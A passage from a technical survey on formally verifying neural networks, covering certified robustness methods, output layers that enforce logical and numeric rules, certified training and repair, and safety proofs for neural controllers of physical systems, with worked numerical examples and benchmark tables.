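| Type of guarantee | deterministic | deterministic | probabilistic, often 99.9% per input |
| Distance it suits best | l-infinity | l2 | l2 |
| Size of network | about 17 million parameters in certified training; 138 million on selected problems | up to 2 billion parameters | any size; 639 million in the 2025 ImageNet results |
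| Cost of a prediction | one pass | one pass | typically 100 passes or more |
| Cost of a certificate | from about one extra pass to many minutes of branch and bound | almost nothing | typically 10,000 to 100,000 passes |
| What it certifies | the network itself, over a region chosen in advance | the network itself, out to a radius that depends on the input | the majority vote, out to a radius that depends on the input |

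The methods also differ in the shape of the region they can handle. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that smoothing measures robustness equally in every direction, while interval methods can account for a network being more sensitive to some changes than others. That matters for controllers such as ACAS Xu, which need a separate limit for each input. Lipschitz networks are also fast enough to produce a certificate with every prediction in real time, which standard smoothing can't do with a large model.

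### Why smoothing struggles with l-infinity distance

For an input with d values, a certified l2 radius of R covers changes of up to R/√d in every value at once, the formula given in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023). These changes form a box whose corners are √d times as far from its centre as its sides are. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An l2 radius of 1 then covers changes of up to 0.66/255 in every value, and covering 8/255 would take a radius of about 12.

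Changing the noise doesn't solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a wide class of noise that is independent for each input value, the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks at the same rate, 1/√d. It also proves that Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best in a broad family of similar distributions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar limit for smoothing in general, if the certificate uses only the probability of the correct class under noise. Using more information about f can give larger radii, but one method that does this was 100 times slower.

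The case against smoothing for l2 distance in high dimensions is weaker. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the l2 radius of 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that length is about σ√d, so the limit is roughly 5σ and doesn't shrink as d grows if σ stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues point out that classifiers can also tolerate more noise in larger images. Averaging each four-by-four block of a 224-pixel-wide image gives a 56-pixel-wide image with a quarter of the noise, so a classifier that needs only the smaller image can tolerate four times the σ.

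### Text and language models

Words can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so certificates for text need a different distance. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method based on Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of this distance. A single pass then gives a number of edits within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

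For some attacks, the direction of the edits matters. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that if an attacker can only insert tokens, the program receives the longer text and has to certify it against deletions, because one of those deletions would restore the original.

The certificates that need less computation are proposed partly for language models, where running the model 2,000 times per input would take a lot of computation. But their guarantee applies to classifiers with a fixed set of labels, so it could cover a language model that sorts messages into categories, but not the free text that a chatbot writes.

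## Can rules other than robustness be guaranteed for every input?

Many rules other than robustness can be guaranteed for every input. If a rule only restricts which outputs can occur together, a designer can add a final layer that never produces an invalid combination. Rules that relate the outputs to the input are harder to guarantee. A layer can enforce some of them, but others require a proof about the trained network, and training or repair can make that proof easier to find.

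### A layer that cannot violate "A implies B"

Suppose a network labels photographs, and every cat (class A) is also an animal (class B). The network gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the program assigns every class whose score reaches a threshold. With h_A = 0.7, h_B = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, the program reports a cat that is not an animal. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, add a final layer that computes

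p_A = h_A, p_B = max(h_A, h_B).

Here p_B becomes 0.7. Since p_B is never below p_A, it reaches every threshold that p_A reaches. This holds for any photograph, including attacked images and images unlike anything in the training data, as long as both classes use the same threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 for cats and 0.8 for animals, scores of 0.7 for both would break the rule again. In a larger hierarchy, each class takes the highest score among itself and all its subclasses.

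The training loss has to change too. Suppose the photograph shows a dog, so A is false and B is true, and the network gives h_A = 0.3 and h_B = 0.1. The layer outputs 0.3 for both classes, and the ordinary loss is −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln 0.3. Its derivative with respect to h_A is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 = −1.9, so gradient descent raises the score for "cat" and does not change h_B. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's loss counts a subclass's score toward a true class only if the subclass is also true. The second term becomes −ln 0.1, and the derivatives are +1.4 for h_A and −10 for h_B, so gradient descent lowers h_A and raises h_B.

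This method is still in wide use. *GHiML* (2026), which labels images of the seabed, calls it the predominant framework for hierarchical labels.

### From one implication to any formula

Rules with several conditions need minimums as well as maximums. For "A and not C imply B", the layer in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) computes

p_B = max(h_B, min(h_A, 1 − p_C)).

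With a threshold of 0.5, if the program assigns A but not C, both terms inside the minimum are at least 0.5, so it also assigns B. The layer has to determine C before it can use "not C", so the rules must allow such an order.

Each rule must also name a label to switch on, which excludes rules like "not both red and green" that only forbid something. *ROAD-R* (2022), a driving dataset with logical rules, notes that the layer therefore can't handle all of the dataset's rules.

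*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues) removes this restriction with an output layer that enforces any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over the labels, and a loss adapted to match. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package of such layers, reports that enforcing all 243 rules on the driving data raised average precision from 0.288 to 0.303. The improvement is small, as one would expect, because the rules prevent the network from placing the same pedestrian on the left and right pavements at once but don't help it detect a pedestrian it has missed.

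### Giving invalid outputs zero probability

The layers above adjust each label's score separately. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, instead compute a probability for each complete assignment y:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is an ordinary probability model whose parameters come from the network, c is 1 if the assignment satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the sum of q · c over all assignments.

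If q treats the outputs as independent, Z is the weighted model count from semantic loss. In the earlier "exactly one" example, the three valid assignments had probabilities 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024, which total 0.582. Semantic loss trains the network to raise that total. The layer instead divides each of the three probabilities by it, giving 0.866, 0.093 and 0.041, and gives every other assignment a probability of exactly zero. The program then chooses a whole valid assignment, which avoids the violations that come from rounding each output separately.

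The division also weakens the objection that independent outputs can't express "red or green, but never both". If each lamp is independently lit with probability 0.9, the probabilities are 0.81 for both, 0.09 for red alone, 0.09 for green alone and 0.01 for neither. Removing "both" and dividing the rest by their total, 0.19, gives about 0.47 for red, 0.47 for green and 0.05 for neither. Ahmed and colleagues can also use a mixture of several independent models for q to represent more complicated dependencies.

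This method again requires compiling the rule into a circuit. Computing Z takes time proportional to the size of that circuit multiplied by the size of the circuit for q, so the method is impractical for rules that have no manageably small circuit.

The table gives results for the grid, sushi and Warcraft tasks, in percent. Some baseline figures differ from those in the 2024 experiments described earlier, so the rows are comparable only with each other.

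| Task | Method | Rule satisfied | Whole answer correct | Individual outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | ordinary | 7.0 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| | semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 | 83.1 |
| | layer | 100 | 37.6 | 88.5 |
| Sushi ranking | ordinary | 2.7 | 1.0 | 75.8 |
| | semantic loss | 69.8 | 15.0 | 72.4 |
| | layer | 100 | 20.8 | 72.4 |
| Warcraft route | ordinary | 56.9 | 55.0 | 97.7 |
| | semantic loss | 61.2 | 59.4 | 97.7 |
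| | layer | 100 | 78.2 | 96.3 |

On all three tasks, the layer gives the highest share of both correct and valid answers. However, almost four-fifths of its sushi rankings are valid but wrong. Errors matter less on Warcraft, because the wrong routes are usually nearly as good as the best one.

### Rules about quantities

Outputs such as prices and positions need rules about numbers. Two recent layers handle any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over linear inequalities, including rules whose permitted values form several separate regions.

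The Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) describe in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, moves an invalid value to the nearest permitted one. If an output x must lie between 1 and 8, and must be at least 6 when it is more than 3, the permitted values are [1, 3] and [6, 8]. The layer therefore changes 4 to 3, 5 to 6 and 9 to 8, and leaves 7 unchanged.

With several outputs, the layer fixes them one at a time in a chosen order, and the earlier values must leave a valid value for each later output. If the limits on x were themselves outputs a and d, with a ≤ x ≤ d, the layer would first have to enforce a ≤ d. A compiler derives all such implied conditions before training, and their number can grow faster than any polynomial.

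Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on five programs that generate artificial tables of data, combining each with five datasets. One rule required houses in two expensive postcodes to cost more than $400,000. Without the layer, more than half the generated records broke a rule in 13 of the 25 combinations, and in five of those every record did. With the layer, no records broke a rule. Classifiers trained on the corrected data usually did better on real data as well. Generating 1,000 records took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with the layer and 0.05 to 0.15 seconds without it. Discarding invalid records and trying again was slower, and for the housing data it produced nothing in 24 hours.

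*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer, the continuous counterpart of Ahmed and colleagues' method. The layer sets a probability density to zero outside the permitted region and divides it by its integral over that region. Such integrals are usually hard to compute, so the layer uses polynomial densities.

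For example, suppose an output y between 0 and 1 must avoid the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and the network supplies the density λ₀ + λ₁y. Over the permitted values, the integral of 1 is 0.8 and the integral of y is 0.4, so dividing the density by 0.8λ₀ + 0.4λ₁ makes it integrate to 1. The network outputs new values of λ₀ and λ₁ for each input, but the program computes 0.8 and 0.4 only once. In two dimensions, the program cuts the permitted region into triangles and integrates over each. The full method also uses squared polynomials, which keep the density from becoming negative.

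Kurscheidt and colleagues used the layer to predict where pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a university campus would go next. They marked buildings and other obstacles by hand on two aerial maps. The layer gave these areas zero probability, while a standard mixture of Gaussians gave them 14% to 21% on average, and an earlier logic-based system gave them 36% to 49%. The layer also gave higher probability to the paths people actually took. Integrating over the most intricate region took 17 seconds, but the position has only two coordinates, and the computation grows quickly as coordinates are added.

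When a hard rule is wrong, it can exclude the correct prediction. If someone walks across ground that the map marks as forbidden, the layer assigns zero probability to the path they took, regardless of the evidence in the input.

### Obeying a rule does not make the answer right

A correction can spread a mistake. If the network gives "cat" a score of 0.7 for a picture of a chair, the max layer raises "animal" to 0.7 as well. The two labels are then consistent, but both are wrong, whereas without the correction only "cat" might have been wrong.

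Labels can obey the hierarchy and still be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' layer and the max layer both guarantee that the predicted labels obey it, but on one gene-function dataset they got the complete set of labels right for only 3.8% and 3.1% of genes, respectively. On a set of medical images, the figures were 86.1% and 79.8%.

An independent test also casts doubt on the claim that enforcing rules generally improves accuracy. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated random rules and data that obey them. They compared CCN+ with an exact solver that corrects an ordinary network's output by flipping as few labels as possible. They also trained a network, without giving it the rules, to predict labels one at a time using the earlier ones. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with an ordinary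 network, in percentage points with standard errors. More clauses per variable means a stricter rule.

| Clauses per variable | CCN+ | Exact solver | One label at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 ± 0.8 | +3.9 ± 0.5 | +7.5 ± 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 ± 1.1 | +2.9 ± 0.6 | +6.2 ± 1.4 |
| 4 | −1.6 ± 1.3 | +1.6 ± 0.6 | +3.1 ± 1.2 |

The network that learned the rules from data was the most accurate and violated them in only 0% to 1.1% of cases, but it isn't guaranteed to follow them for every input. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest running its output through the solver, which would provide that guarantee.

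For real-valued outputs, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer did much worse than the solver. At two clauses per variable, it raised the average error by 38%, whereas the solver lowered it by 3%. With stricter rules, the layer's compilation timed out. Buleshnyi and colleagues think the errors probably arise because the layer corrects one output at a time. For example, if the rule is "x ≤ 0 or y ≥ 10" and the network outputs x = 0.1 and y = 0, a layer that fixes x first keeps it at 0.1, because some value of y would still satisfy the rule. It then has to move y to 10. The solver instead lowers x to 0, which also satisfies the rule and stays much closer to the network's prediction.

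### When the rule mentions the input

A layer can also enforce "if the input lies in X, the output must lie in Y", as long as a program can test whether the input lies in X. For example, the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder directly ahead applies when five numbers fall within simple limits. A wrapper could check those limits and, whenever "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, raise that score above another one. This would guarantee the rule without any proof about the 300 ReLUs, although the output may jump at the edge of X. Run-time shields for controllers work similarly.

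Ahmed and colleagues' grid experiment already includes a rule of this kind, because the predicted path may use only the edges present in the input. Such rules need an extra check in advance that every possible input has a permitted output, or the layer will sometimes have nothing valid to return. Buleshnyi and colleagues run this check with an SMT solver before they accept a rule.

Other rules have conditions that no program can test when the network runs, or compare the outputs for different inputs:

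| Rule | What can guarantee it |
|---|---|
| Never report two opposite faces of a die | a layer over the outputs |
| Do not report "clear of conflict" for these distances, angles and speeds | a layer that also reads the inputs, or a proof over the region |
| If a photograph really shows footwear, score its true class above all clothing | a proof around each labelled photograph |
| Give the same class to every input within ε | a proof around each input, or a design that limits how fast the outputs change |

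In the third case, a layer would need information about what the photograph shows, which is what the network is supposed to determine. In the fourth, correcting one output on its own doesn't help, because the rule depends on the network's outputs at all the neighbouring inputs.

### Training until the bounds prove the formula

Certified training extends naturally from robustness to other formulas. It replaces the value of the logical loss at sampled points with a proved upper bound over the region. For "5 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ 10", take the loss

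max(5 − f, f − 10),

which is zero or less exactly when the rule holds. If bound propagation shows that f stays between 6 and 11 over the region, the loss is at most max(5 − 6, 11 − 10) = 1. Gradient descent can lower this bound. Once it reaches zero, the rule holds for every input in the region, with no attack involved.

Rules with "or" are harder to guarantee. Suppose y₁ = x and y₂ = −x for x in [−1, 1], and the rule is "y₁ ≥ 0 or y₂ ≥ 0". The rule always holds, but each output can be as low as −1, so bounding the outputs separately gives the loss min(−y₁, −y₂) an upper bound of 1. Training on that bound would change a network that already satisfies the rule. Splitting the input region at x = 0 solves the problem, since y₁ is never negative on the right half and y₂ is never negative on the left.

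Abstraction-refinement training puts this cutting inside the training loop:

1. Cover the region X with boxes and compute an upper bound on the logical loss over each box.
2. Update the weights to lower the positive bounds together with the ordinary prediction loss.
3. Split the boxes with the worst bounds and repeat.
4. Stop when no box has a positive bound, which proves the rule for all of X.

The method suits ACAS Xu because its rules often contain an "or". "Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score" means that at least one of the four turn advisories scores lower, and which one does may vary across the region. With only five inputs, halving each range once gives 32 boxes, and halving each four times gives about a million. For a 784-pixel image, halving each range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The loop may also never finish, because gradient descent can fail to find suitable weights,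 or the rule may conflict with the training data.

### How far can a better logical loss go without proved bounds?

Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, keep the attack but choose a loss whose gradient is never zero. For "f ≤ 5", they use ln(1 + e^(f − 5)). At f = 4, where DL2's loss is flat, this loss has a gradient of 0.27, so the attack can keep searching for a nearby violation.

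One experiment tested the loss on the rule that a network must not report two opposite faces of a die at once. A verifier then checked whether the rule held for every input in the neighbourhood of each test photograph. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved, ε = 4/255 | Proved, ε = 8/255 | Proved, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 85.8 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
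| DL2 | 82.6 | 51.5 | 16.2 | 1.5 |
| new logic | 78.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.2 |

The ordinary network obeyed the rule on 97.1% of the unaltered photographs, so nearly all its failures came from small perturbations. The new loss removed almost all of these failures, but accuracy fell by seven points. These results are tentative because the percentages come from only 68 photographs and Flinkow and Monahan present the work as still in progress. Part of the drop in accuracy could also come from the network reporting fewer faces, which would make it less likely to break the rule by reporting two opposite ones.

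The proofs cover small neighbourhoods of those 68 photographs. A layer such as CCN+ would enforce the same rule on every photograph, because the rule concerns only the outputs. Training for verification makes more sense when a layer can't enforce the rule, or when engineers need the network itself to comply without a correction.

### Retraining on counterexamples

When verification fails, the verifier often returns an input that breaks the rule. Flinkow and Monahan describe a cycle in which engineers add such counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again. Counterexamples from a complete verifier are useful for training because they can include violations that an attack misses.

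Retraining on a counterexample provides no guarantee by itself. The network may learn the right output there and still break the rule at a nearby point. Retraining also changes weights that affect every other input, so proofs about the previous network no longer apply. Engineers have to verify all the rules again after each round, and the cycle may never end. If it ends with a proof, the guarantee covers exactly the regions that the verifier checked in the last round.

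Training for one rule can also make a network less accurate on its main task. Flinkow and Monahan report that the drone controller's typical error more than tripled, from 0.00036 to about 0.0012, after they trained it to pitch up under certain conditions. With DL2, the rule held under attack in 95.3% of test cases, up from none before training, but this does not prove that it holds for every input.

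### Repairing a trained network

Provable repair starts from a trained network and looks for a small change to its weights that makes the rule hold. The simplest form changes only the last layer. This doesn't affect the values entering that layer, so for any given input, the output depends linearly on the layer's weights. If the rule is a set of linear inequalities on the output, a linear program can find the smallest change that satisfies it at any finite list of inputs.

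The same method can cover whole regions. Within a piece of the input space where every ReLU input keeps its sign, the network is linear, so every output is a weighted average of the outputs at the corners. If the outputs at the corners satisfy a linear inequality, so does every output in that piece.

The small network from earlier illustrates both the guarantee and its side effects. Its output is y = v₁·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + v₂·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with v₁ = v₂ = 1 and inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose a new rule requires y ≤ 1.5 in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The network is linear there, so the rule holds throughout the triangle if it holds at the corners, where the outputs are 0, 2v₁ and 0. This requires 2v₁ ≤ 1.5, so the smallest repair is to lower v₁ to 0.75.

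The repair guarantees nothing outside the triangle. At (1, −1), the output is still 2. At (1, 0), where no correction was requested, the repair lowers y from 2 to 1.75, which introduces an error if 2 was the right answer. A linear program can include some correct examples as constraints, but this protects only those inputs.

Repairing the last layer is also impossible if two inputs produce the same values just before it but need different outputs. Changing an earlier layer gives more freedom but moves the boundaries between the linear pieces, so checking the old corners no longer proves the rule. A region of image space can also contain too many pieces to list, so this kind of repair is most practical for small networks with few inputs, or for a limited number of specific mistakes.

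## What has to be proved when a network controls a physical system?

When a network controls a physical system, a safety proof has to cover the whole sequence of states that follows, not just one output. Each output changes the system's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Small errors can grow from step to step, or carry the system into states where nobody has verified the network. The proof therefore needs a model of the physical system, which control engineers call the plant.

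### An example with one state variable

Suppose a single number x describes the plant, and the controller's output u changes it at each step:

next x = 0.5x + u.

A verifier has proved that for every x in [−1, 1], the network's output is within 0.1 of −0.3x. The output is then −0.3x + e, where the error e lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the closed loop follows

next x = 0.2x + e.

If x is between −1 and 1, the next x is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 from zero. The state therefore never leaves [−1, 1], and the proof about the network applies at every later step. A set that the system cannot leave after entering it is called an invariant set. Repeating the calculation gives limits of 0.3, 0.16, 0.132 and 0.1264, which approach 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125. The state settles within 0.125 of zero, but it may never reach zero because the network's error can persist.

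If the plant's coefficient changes from 0.5 to 1.4, the same network's proof still holds, but the loop becomes next x = 1.1x + e. Even if the network outputs exactly −0.3x, x grows by 10% per step. Starting from 0.5, x passes 1 on the eighth step and leaves the region the proof covers.

The original argument works for any coefficient a with |a − 0.3| + 0.1 ≤ 1, that is, from −0.6 to 1.2. An engineer who knows a only roughly can still rely on the proof if every possible value lies in that range.

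### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach from a set of starting states. Computing them exactly is usually intractable. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, tools instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain every possible next state, then repeat the calculation from that set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe up to the time limit, but an overlap doesn't establish whether the system is safe or unsafe.

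Any excess in one set carries over into the next. Much of this excess can come from bounding the plant and the network separately. In the example, if x is within r of zero, then 0.5x is within 0.5r and u is within 0.3r + 0.1. Adding these bounds gives 0.8r + 0.1, which doesn't account for u pushing x back towards zero. When this calculation is repeated, the bound settles at 0.5, four times the correct limit.

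The error is worse when the plant coefficient is 0.8. The true loop is next x = 0.5x + e, where |e| is at most 0.1, so x settles within 0.2 of zero. Bounding the state and the control input separately turns a bound of r on |x| into 1.1r + 0.1 after one step, so the computed set grows at every step even though the system is stable.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids much of this by combining the plant and the network into one computation that spans many time steps. Its tool, CLIPPER, uses linear relaxation to express later states in terms of the starting state. It also extends branch and bound to split the range of an intermediate state as well as a neuron's sign. It still reports each reachable set as an axis-aligned box, which fits poorly when the set rotates.

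Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. It proved six of the eight true rules and computed reachable sets for the four systems whose rules are false. CORA, the best of the older tools, handled eight problems in total. These tests used discrete-time approximations of the plants, so the proofs do not cover the plants' motion between steps.

Another option is to work backwards from the unsafe states to find which earlier states could lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis, partly because reachability analysis becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows.

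### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems under computer control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its neural-network category, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers were small, with at most five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons.

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the distance between them must stay at or above

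10 + 1.4 × the following car's speed,

which is about 52 metres at the start. All four tools proved this, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

VerticalCAS is a closed-loop test based on ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. Every second, the system issues an advisory and the pilot chooses an acceleration that complies with it. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, whatever compliant accelerations the pilot chooses.

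The tools simplified the pilot's choices to two strategies. If the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, the rule held for the two slowest descents. If the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together, the rule held only for the slowest. The original rule is therefore false for three of the four descent rates. It is unresolved for the slowest, because a pilot could also mix the two strategies. The rule considers only height, and the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the test ends, so a violation does not mean a near collision.

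The table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove other rules. A dash means the tool's results do not include the problem.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | undecided |
| Robot navigation, set-based controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
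| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | – | – | undecided |

Nobody solved the docking problem, in which the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. CORA's simulated flights looked stable, but the set of states it computed kept growing, as in the example with coefficient 0.8. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft obeyed the limit only after halving the range of starting velocities.

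Frequent control steps also cause difficulty. In one benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, producing a new output every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in all. CORA proved the rule after cutting each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The tools decided essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

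How often the controller updates can also decide whether a rule holds. Three tools proved a rule for a single pendulum whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, treats the controller as updating continuously, and a simulation with continuous updates broke the rule for the same network and pendulum.

### Training a controller to be verifiable

The navigation results show how much training can help. The easier controller came from set-based reinforcement learning, which Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) developed in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary actor-critic reinforcement learning, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the future reward. The actor learns from one state at a time.

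The set-based version surrounds each state with a box of possible measurement errors and computes a set that contains every action the actor could output in response. Training rewards good actions and penalises the logarithm of the set's width. As in certified training, this keeps the computed sets small, but a tool still has to verify the finished controller.

Wendl and colleagues could verify these controllers for measurement errors up to nine times larger than controllers trained with the other methods could tolerate. Adversarially trained controllers did well against the attacks used in their training, but their proved worst-case reward was no better than that of ordinary controllers. The networks had only two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons. The most robust version behaved more cautiously, so a simulated quadrotor took longer to reach its goal.

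### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachability analysis usually stops at a time limit. A Lyapunov function V can give a guarantee without one. It assigns each state a number, somewhat like energy, that falls as the system approaches its target. If the target is x = 0, the conditions are

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(next x) < V(x) for every other x.

The conditions usually hold only in a limited region, so the proof also has to show that the system stays there. A common method is to choose a threshold c low enough that every state with V(x) < c lies inside the region and no single step from such a state can leave the region. From any of these states, V keeps falling and the system approaches the target. The set of all starting states that lead to the target is called the region of attraction.

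In the scalar example, V(x) = |x| satisfies V(next x) ≤ 0.2|x| + 0.1. This bound is less than |x| only when |x| > 0.125. V therefore proves that the state gets close to zero, but not that it converges to zero.

A barrier function B proves safety without requiring the system to reach a target. B must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(next x) must be at most zero too. The system can then never reach an unsafe state. In the example, if the states outside [−1, 1] are unsafe, B(x) = |x| − 1 works with coefficient 0.5 and fails with 1.4.

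Each of these conditions concerns at most one time step, so a verifier doesn't have to follow a long trajectory, and errors don't accumulate. Finding a suitable function is the difficult part, so researchers often train a second network, together with the controller, to represent V or B.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train in three stages:

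1. The controller learns to imitate a standard linear controller.
2. The Lyapunov network learns to fit that controller, using states at which a PGD attack finds that V fails to fall.
3. Both networks train together. A solver then checks the condition over small boxes that cover the region, and any counterexamples go back into the training data.

The preferred design makes V positive automatically, so the solver only has to check that V falls. It computes V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that always keeps different inputs a minimum distance apart. On an inverted pendulum, the average certified region had an area of 821, compared with 324 for a simple quadratic V. On a path-following vehicle, the quadratic V had the larger region, with an area of 56 compared with 24. The solver skips a small neighbourhood of the target, where V barely changes, so the proof does not show that the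 system converges to the target itself.

Proofs become much harder as the number of state variables grows. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for nine systems and checked each as rigorously as they could:

| State variables | Strongest evidence | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | formal proof of the Lyapunov condition | 3 to 4 seconds |
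| 4 | formal proof of the Lyapunov condition | 21 hours |
| 6 | no violation under attack; for one system, also a proof that trajectories cannot leave a certain set | 58 hours for that proof |
| 12 | over a million simulated trajectories converged | – |

Their regions of attraction were 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The largest improvement was for a six-variable system, but the only evidence for the full region there is an attack, which searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition. For the four-variable system, the region was more than 330 times larger, and a proof covers all of it. For the 12-variable system, longer attacks often still found violations, although every simulated trajectory converged. A violation means that the Lyapunov function V is not a valid certificate, but the controller may still work.

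For barrier functions, a training loss of zero can sometimes prove that the barrier is valid. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this by computing the loss over whole sets of states instead of sampled points. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) does it using networks whose outputs can change in only one direction as an input rises.

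### Shields and backup controllers

A run-time shield makes it possible to use a controller that nobody has verified. The shield checks each proposed action and substitutes a safe one when necessary. In the method of Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, engineers first verify that a simple backup controller keeps the system inside a safe set. At each step, the program predicts the next state:

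- If the proposed action keeps the system inside the safe set, the program carries it out.
- Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

Whether the main controller or the backup acts, the next state is in the safe set. The same holds at every later step, so the system stays there forever. The main controller can be a network of any size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that this approach greatly simplifies verification if the backup is, for example, a linear controller.

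The shield depends on the plant model as much as the other proofs do. If the safe set in the scalar example is [−1, 1] and the main controller proposes u = 0.6 at x = 0.6, a shield that assumes a coefficient of 0.5 predicts a next state of 0.9 and allows the action. If the real coefficient is 1.4, the next state is 1.44, which is outside the safe set.

Clement and colleagues verified their backup controller on a neural network's approximation of the plant. Their theorem assumes that this approximation is exact throughout the safe set, which is unlikely for a learned approximation. Their shield prevented all violations in simulation and on a small physical racing car, which is encouraging but does not prove that the real car will always be safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris that seemed to meet its requirements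 in simulation, but hardware tests revealed gaps that the simulation had not shown.

One remedy is to verify a range of possible plants instead of a single one. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate from samples how likely each action is to lead to each next state, with a margin for error. Their shield allows only behaviour that meets the safety requirement under the worst probabilities within that margin. The guarantee holds with high confidence, as long as the samples come from the environment in which the system will operate.

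### When the controller sees through a camera

A controller that uses a camera is harder to verify, because the proof also needs a model of what the camera would show in each state. No simple formula turns a car's position and speed into an image, so researchers train a network to generate the images. They then verify a loop in which this network turns the state into an image, the controller turns the image into an action, and the action leads to the next state.

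The guarantee covers the real system only to the extent that the generated images are faithful. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a generated image is faithful enough if the controller responds to it as it would to the real one, even if some pixels differ. Checking this for every possible scene is a separate problem.

The image model must also represent how images of the same state vary. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a model whose inputs have a physical meaning, such as the lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of conditions. Earlier generators produced variation from random numbers with no physical meaning, so it was unclear which real conditions a proof covered.

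An earlier verifier left 38% of the starting states undecided on a greyscale emergency-braking problem with an older image generator. The new procedure decided every starting state on that problem, and more than 80% on the colour version with the new image model. The decided states include those from which the car fails as well as those from which it is provably safe.

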